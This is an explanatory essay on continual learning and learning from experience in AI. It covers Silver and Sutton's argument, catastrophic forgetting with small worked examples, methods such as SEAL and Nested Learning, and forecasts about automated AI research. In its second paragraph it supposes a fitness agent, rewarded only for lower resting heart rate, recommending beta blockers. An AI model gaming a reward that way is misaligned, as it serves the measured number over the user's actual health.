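David Silver helped build DeepMind's programs for Atari games and Go, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. They argue that useful human data will run out and can't teach a model anything people don't already know, so agents should produce their own data by acting. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning.

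Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the results of an action. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it may reject a good but unusual one, while someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. For a goal such as "improve my fitness", a network could combine the user's heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, and adjust the combination if the user was dissatisfied. The choice of measurements still matters, because an agent rewarded only for lowering resting heart rate might recommend beta blockers, which do that without making anyone fitter.

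Part of this argument has proved correct. Rewards from tests and proof checkers have become central to training, and Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that an AI system has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. But Silver and Sutton also wanted agents to keep learning from a single stream of experience lasting months or years, and developers still train mostly on separate tasks and stop training before release.

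Sutton took a more radical position in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that supervised learning "is not something that happens in nature", since squirrels learn about the world without going to school. He thinks language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that an ordinary conversation contains no indication of the right answer. Patel suggested that a model could start with human text and then learn from experience. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice, because researchers became attached to that approach. The recent results in mathematics count against his claim, since the models behind them began with human text. Sutton could reply that a proof, unlike most knowledge of the world, needs no observation.

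Sutton also denied that imitation is a basic process of animal learning, and the evidence that Dupoux and colleagues cite is mixed. Infants roll, crawl and wobble before they walk, rather than copying adults, and children with hearing loss babble too. But researchers have observed imitation in several species, and a chimpanzee that sees another get food may find its own way to the same result. When Patel mentioned Arctic seal hunting, which nobody could work out alone, Sutton agreed that people have to learn it from their elders. He considered this a small addition to trial and error, though imitation has played a very large part in how language models learn.

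### Do animals make their own labels?

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, agrees that nature doesn't provide labelled training sets, but replies that a learner can often construct its own targets, and that this process has nearly the same structure as supervised learning. His examples include next-word prediction, game-playing programs that predict the value of a position, and image generators that learn to predict the noise a program added to a picture.

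Animals may do something similar. In reinforcement learning, the error in a prediction of future reward is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the reward the learner expects from situation s, and r is what it gets on the way to the next situation, s′. Suppose Rex is dozing and expects 0.1. He hears his owner pick up the lead, and his expectation rises to 0.9. Nothing good has happened yet, so r is 0, and with γ = 1 the error is +0.8. If she hangs the lead up again and his expectation falls back to 0.1, the error is −0.8. Dopamine signals in mammals' brains follow errors of this kind closely. The next moment corrects Rex's earlier prediction, as a label would, although nobody provided one.

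Sutton and Rothschild disagree less than their slogans suggest. Sutton objects to learning from examples of correct behaviour, which animals seldom get, but he accepts prediction as a basic form of animal learning. Rothschild's examples are mostly predictions, which he calls supervised because he uses the term broadly enough to include self-supervised learning. He also concedes that almost any problem has some possible target, and that the difficulty is finding one a network can learn from. For instance, networks still don't recover Newton's laws from observations of objects that obey them.

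In each of Rothschild's successful cases, researchers found the target and built the training process around it. His argument is therefore a good answer to Sutton's claim about nature, but not to the objection that people manage the learning. If anything, he gives researchers more credit than usual, because he thinks their ingenuity in recasting problems mattered as much as larger computers.

### How new training overwrites old skill

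A simple way to get continual learning would be to keep running gradient descent while a model is in use. But training on something new tends to damage what the model has already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A model with two parameters is enough to show why. It predicts how many cups of food a dog eats in a day by starting with w₁ and adding w₂ if the dog is old. Both start at 0. Rex is old and eats 2 cups, so gradient descent raises both parameters equally until each is 1. Then the family gets a young dog that eats 3 cups. The prediction for a young dog uses only w₁, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The model is now right about the new dog but predicts 4 cups for Rex.

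The model could have fitted both dogs with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. Ordinary training would have found these values by showing the two dogs repeatedly in random order, so that Rex's example kept correcting the weights. Real experience isn't shuffled, and old examples may never return. A large network uses the same parameters for many skills, so learning something new can affect seemingly unrelated abilities.

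The most obvious remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. It works well, but somebody has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. Another method, elastic weight consolidation, comes from a 2017 paper by DeepMind. It adds a penalty for changing parameters that mattered to earlier tasks:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is a parameter's old value, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depended on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, if the penalty on each parameter has the same weight as the squared error on the new dog, training minimises (w₁ − 3)² + (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)². This gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, so the prediction is one cup too low for the new dog and one too high for Rex. Protecting each parameter separately slows the forgetting here but doesn't find the solution that fits both dogs.

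Networks can also lose the ability to learn new things. Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two ImageNet categories apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent by the 2,000th task, about the same as a much simpler model. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a few of the least useful units. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. But the Alberta experiments mostly measured how well networks learned new tasks, so they are not strong evidence that the method preserves old skills.

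### Notes, self-made lessons and slow parameters

Developers of agents mostly avoid the problem by leaving the parameters unchanged. Instead, an agent can keep a long history in its input, or write notes and read them later. This can help a great deal, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and a person can read or correct the notes. But long inputs take a lot of computation. A standard Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a million tokens make about 500 billion pairs, and doubling the length roughly quadruples that number.

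Notes are also better for facts than for skills. In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel called continual learning "a huge bottleneck". He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after a mistake and giving the next one written instructions. However good the instructions were, the next pupil would not play well at once. The comparison somewhat understates the ability of language models, which start with far more relevant practice than a new pupil, but it fits skills that are hard to put into words.

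SEAL, a method from MIT in 2025, has a model write its own training material. Given a passage, the model writes down what follows from it and then fine-tunes on that text. Reinforcement learning rewards it for writing material that improves its later answers. The researchers then asked a model with 7 billion parameters questions about a passage it could no longer see:

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
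|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model | 46.3% |
| Its own notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

The model learned to write slightly better lessons for itself than a much stronger model wrote for it. But when it was trained on passages one after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. People also chose the passages and supplied the questions used for the reward.

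Google's Nested Learning, also from 2025, treats a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Suppose one group of parameters changes every 16 tokens, another every 1,000 and a third every million. A 2,000-token conversation would change the first group 125 times, the second twice and the third not at all. The fast parameters can learn new information while the slow ones preserve older knowledge. Google's test model, Hope, did better than standard Transformers on language and common-sense tests, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters. The tests also didn't measure whether an agent could build up skill over months of work.

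Self-distillation fine-tuning, a method from January 2026, uses a model to train itself. A model usually does a task better when its input includes a worked example. The version with the example scores answers written by the version without it, and training moves the second version towards the first. Because the model learns from its own answers, its parameters need to change less. In the developers' experiments, models trained this way learned new skills more accurately than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot much less, though somebody still has to provide the worked examples.

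Other researchers have been adapting speech recognisers, robots and language models during use. Dupoux and colleagues find this work exciting but call the changes minor compared with those in a child who learns a whole language through ordinary life.

### Working without learning on the job

A company can improve its agents without solving any of this. Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Sutton in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, points out that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it doesn't. Suppose a thousand copies of an agent work for a week and record their mistakes. Developers filter the records, retrain the model and replace every copy, so each one benefits from the other 999 copies' mistakes. Human colleagues can't share experience that completely. People would still manage the learning, but the agents could work alone between updates.

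Retraining like this is better for fixing mistakes that many customers have in common than for learning the habits of one small firm, which may have too few records to train on and may not want to share them. After six months, an employee there knows which client dislikes phone calls and why the last database project failed. An agent can keep some of this in its notes, but continual learning would probably be most valuable in long jobs that depend on such knowledge.

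Patel takes the problem seriously but still expects rapid progress. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that training models separately to use browsers and spreadsheets would make little sense if a machine that learned as people do were close. On 13 November 2026, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

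In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, he still held that models are less productive because they lack the ability to learn on the job, and that a system like GPT-6 could not automate all white-collar work. But he had changed his view of AI research, where a program can often measure whether an idea worked.

Patel cites an assessment by METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic. METR found that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up was probably due to its use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

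If Patel is right, models that can't learn on the job might help to invent ones that can. Forgetting seems a promising problem for them to work on, because a program can train a network on a series of tasks, retest it on the first and then try another idea. It is harder to measure whether an agent has become a better colleague after six months. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) agrees that AI will make experiments much easier, and expects models to be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years. But he doubts that this will make them "dramatically different in nature".

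Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, mainly for another reason. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, from 27 November, he doubts that better software alone, with a fixed supply of computing and real-world data, would keep speeding up AI research for long. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

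Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took part in the same discussion, puts the chance above 50 per cent. He expects limits such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI research is automated. Erdil predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Models whose parameters stay fixed in use could conceivably do both.
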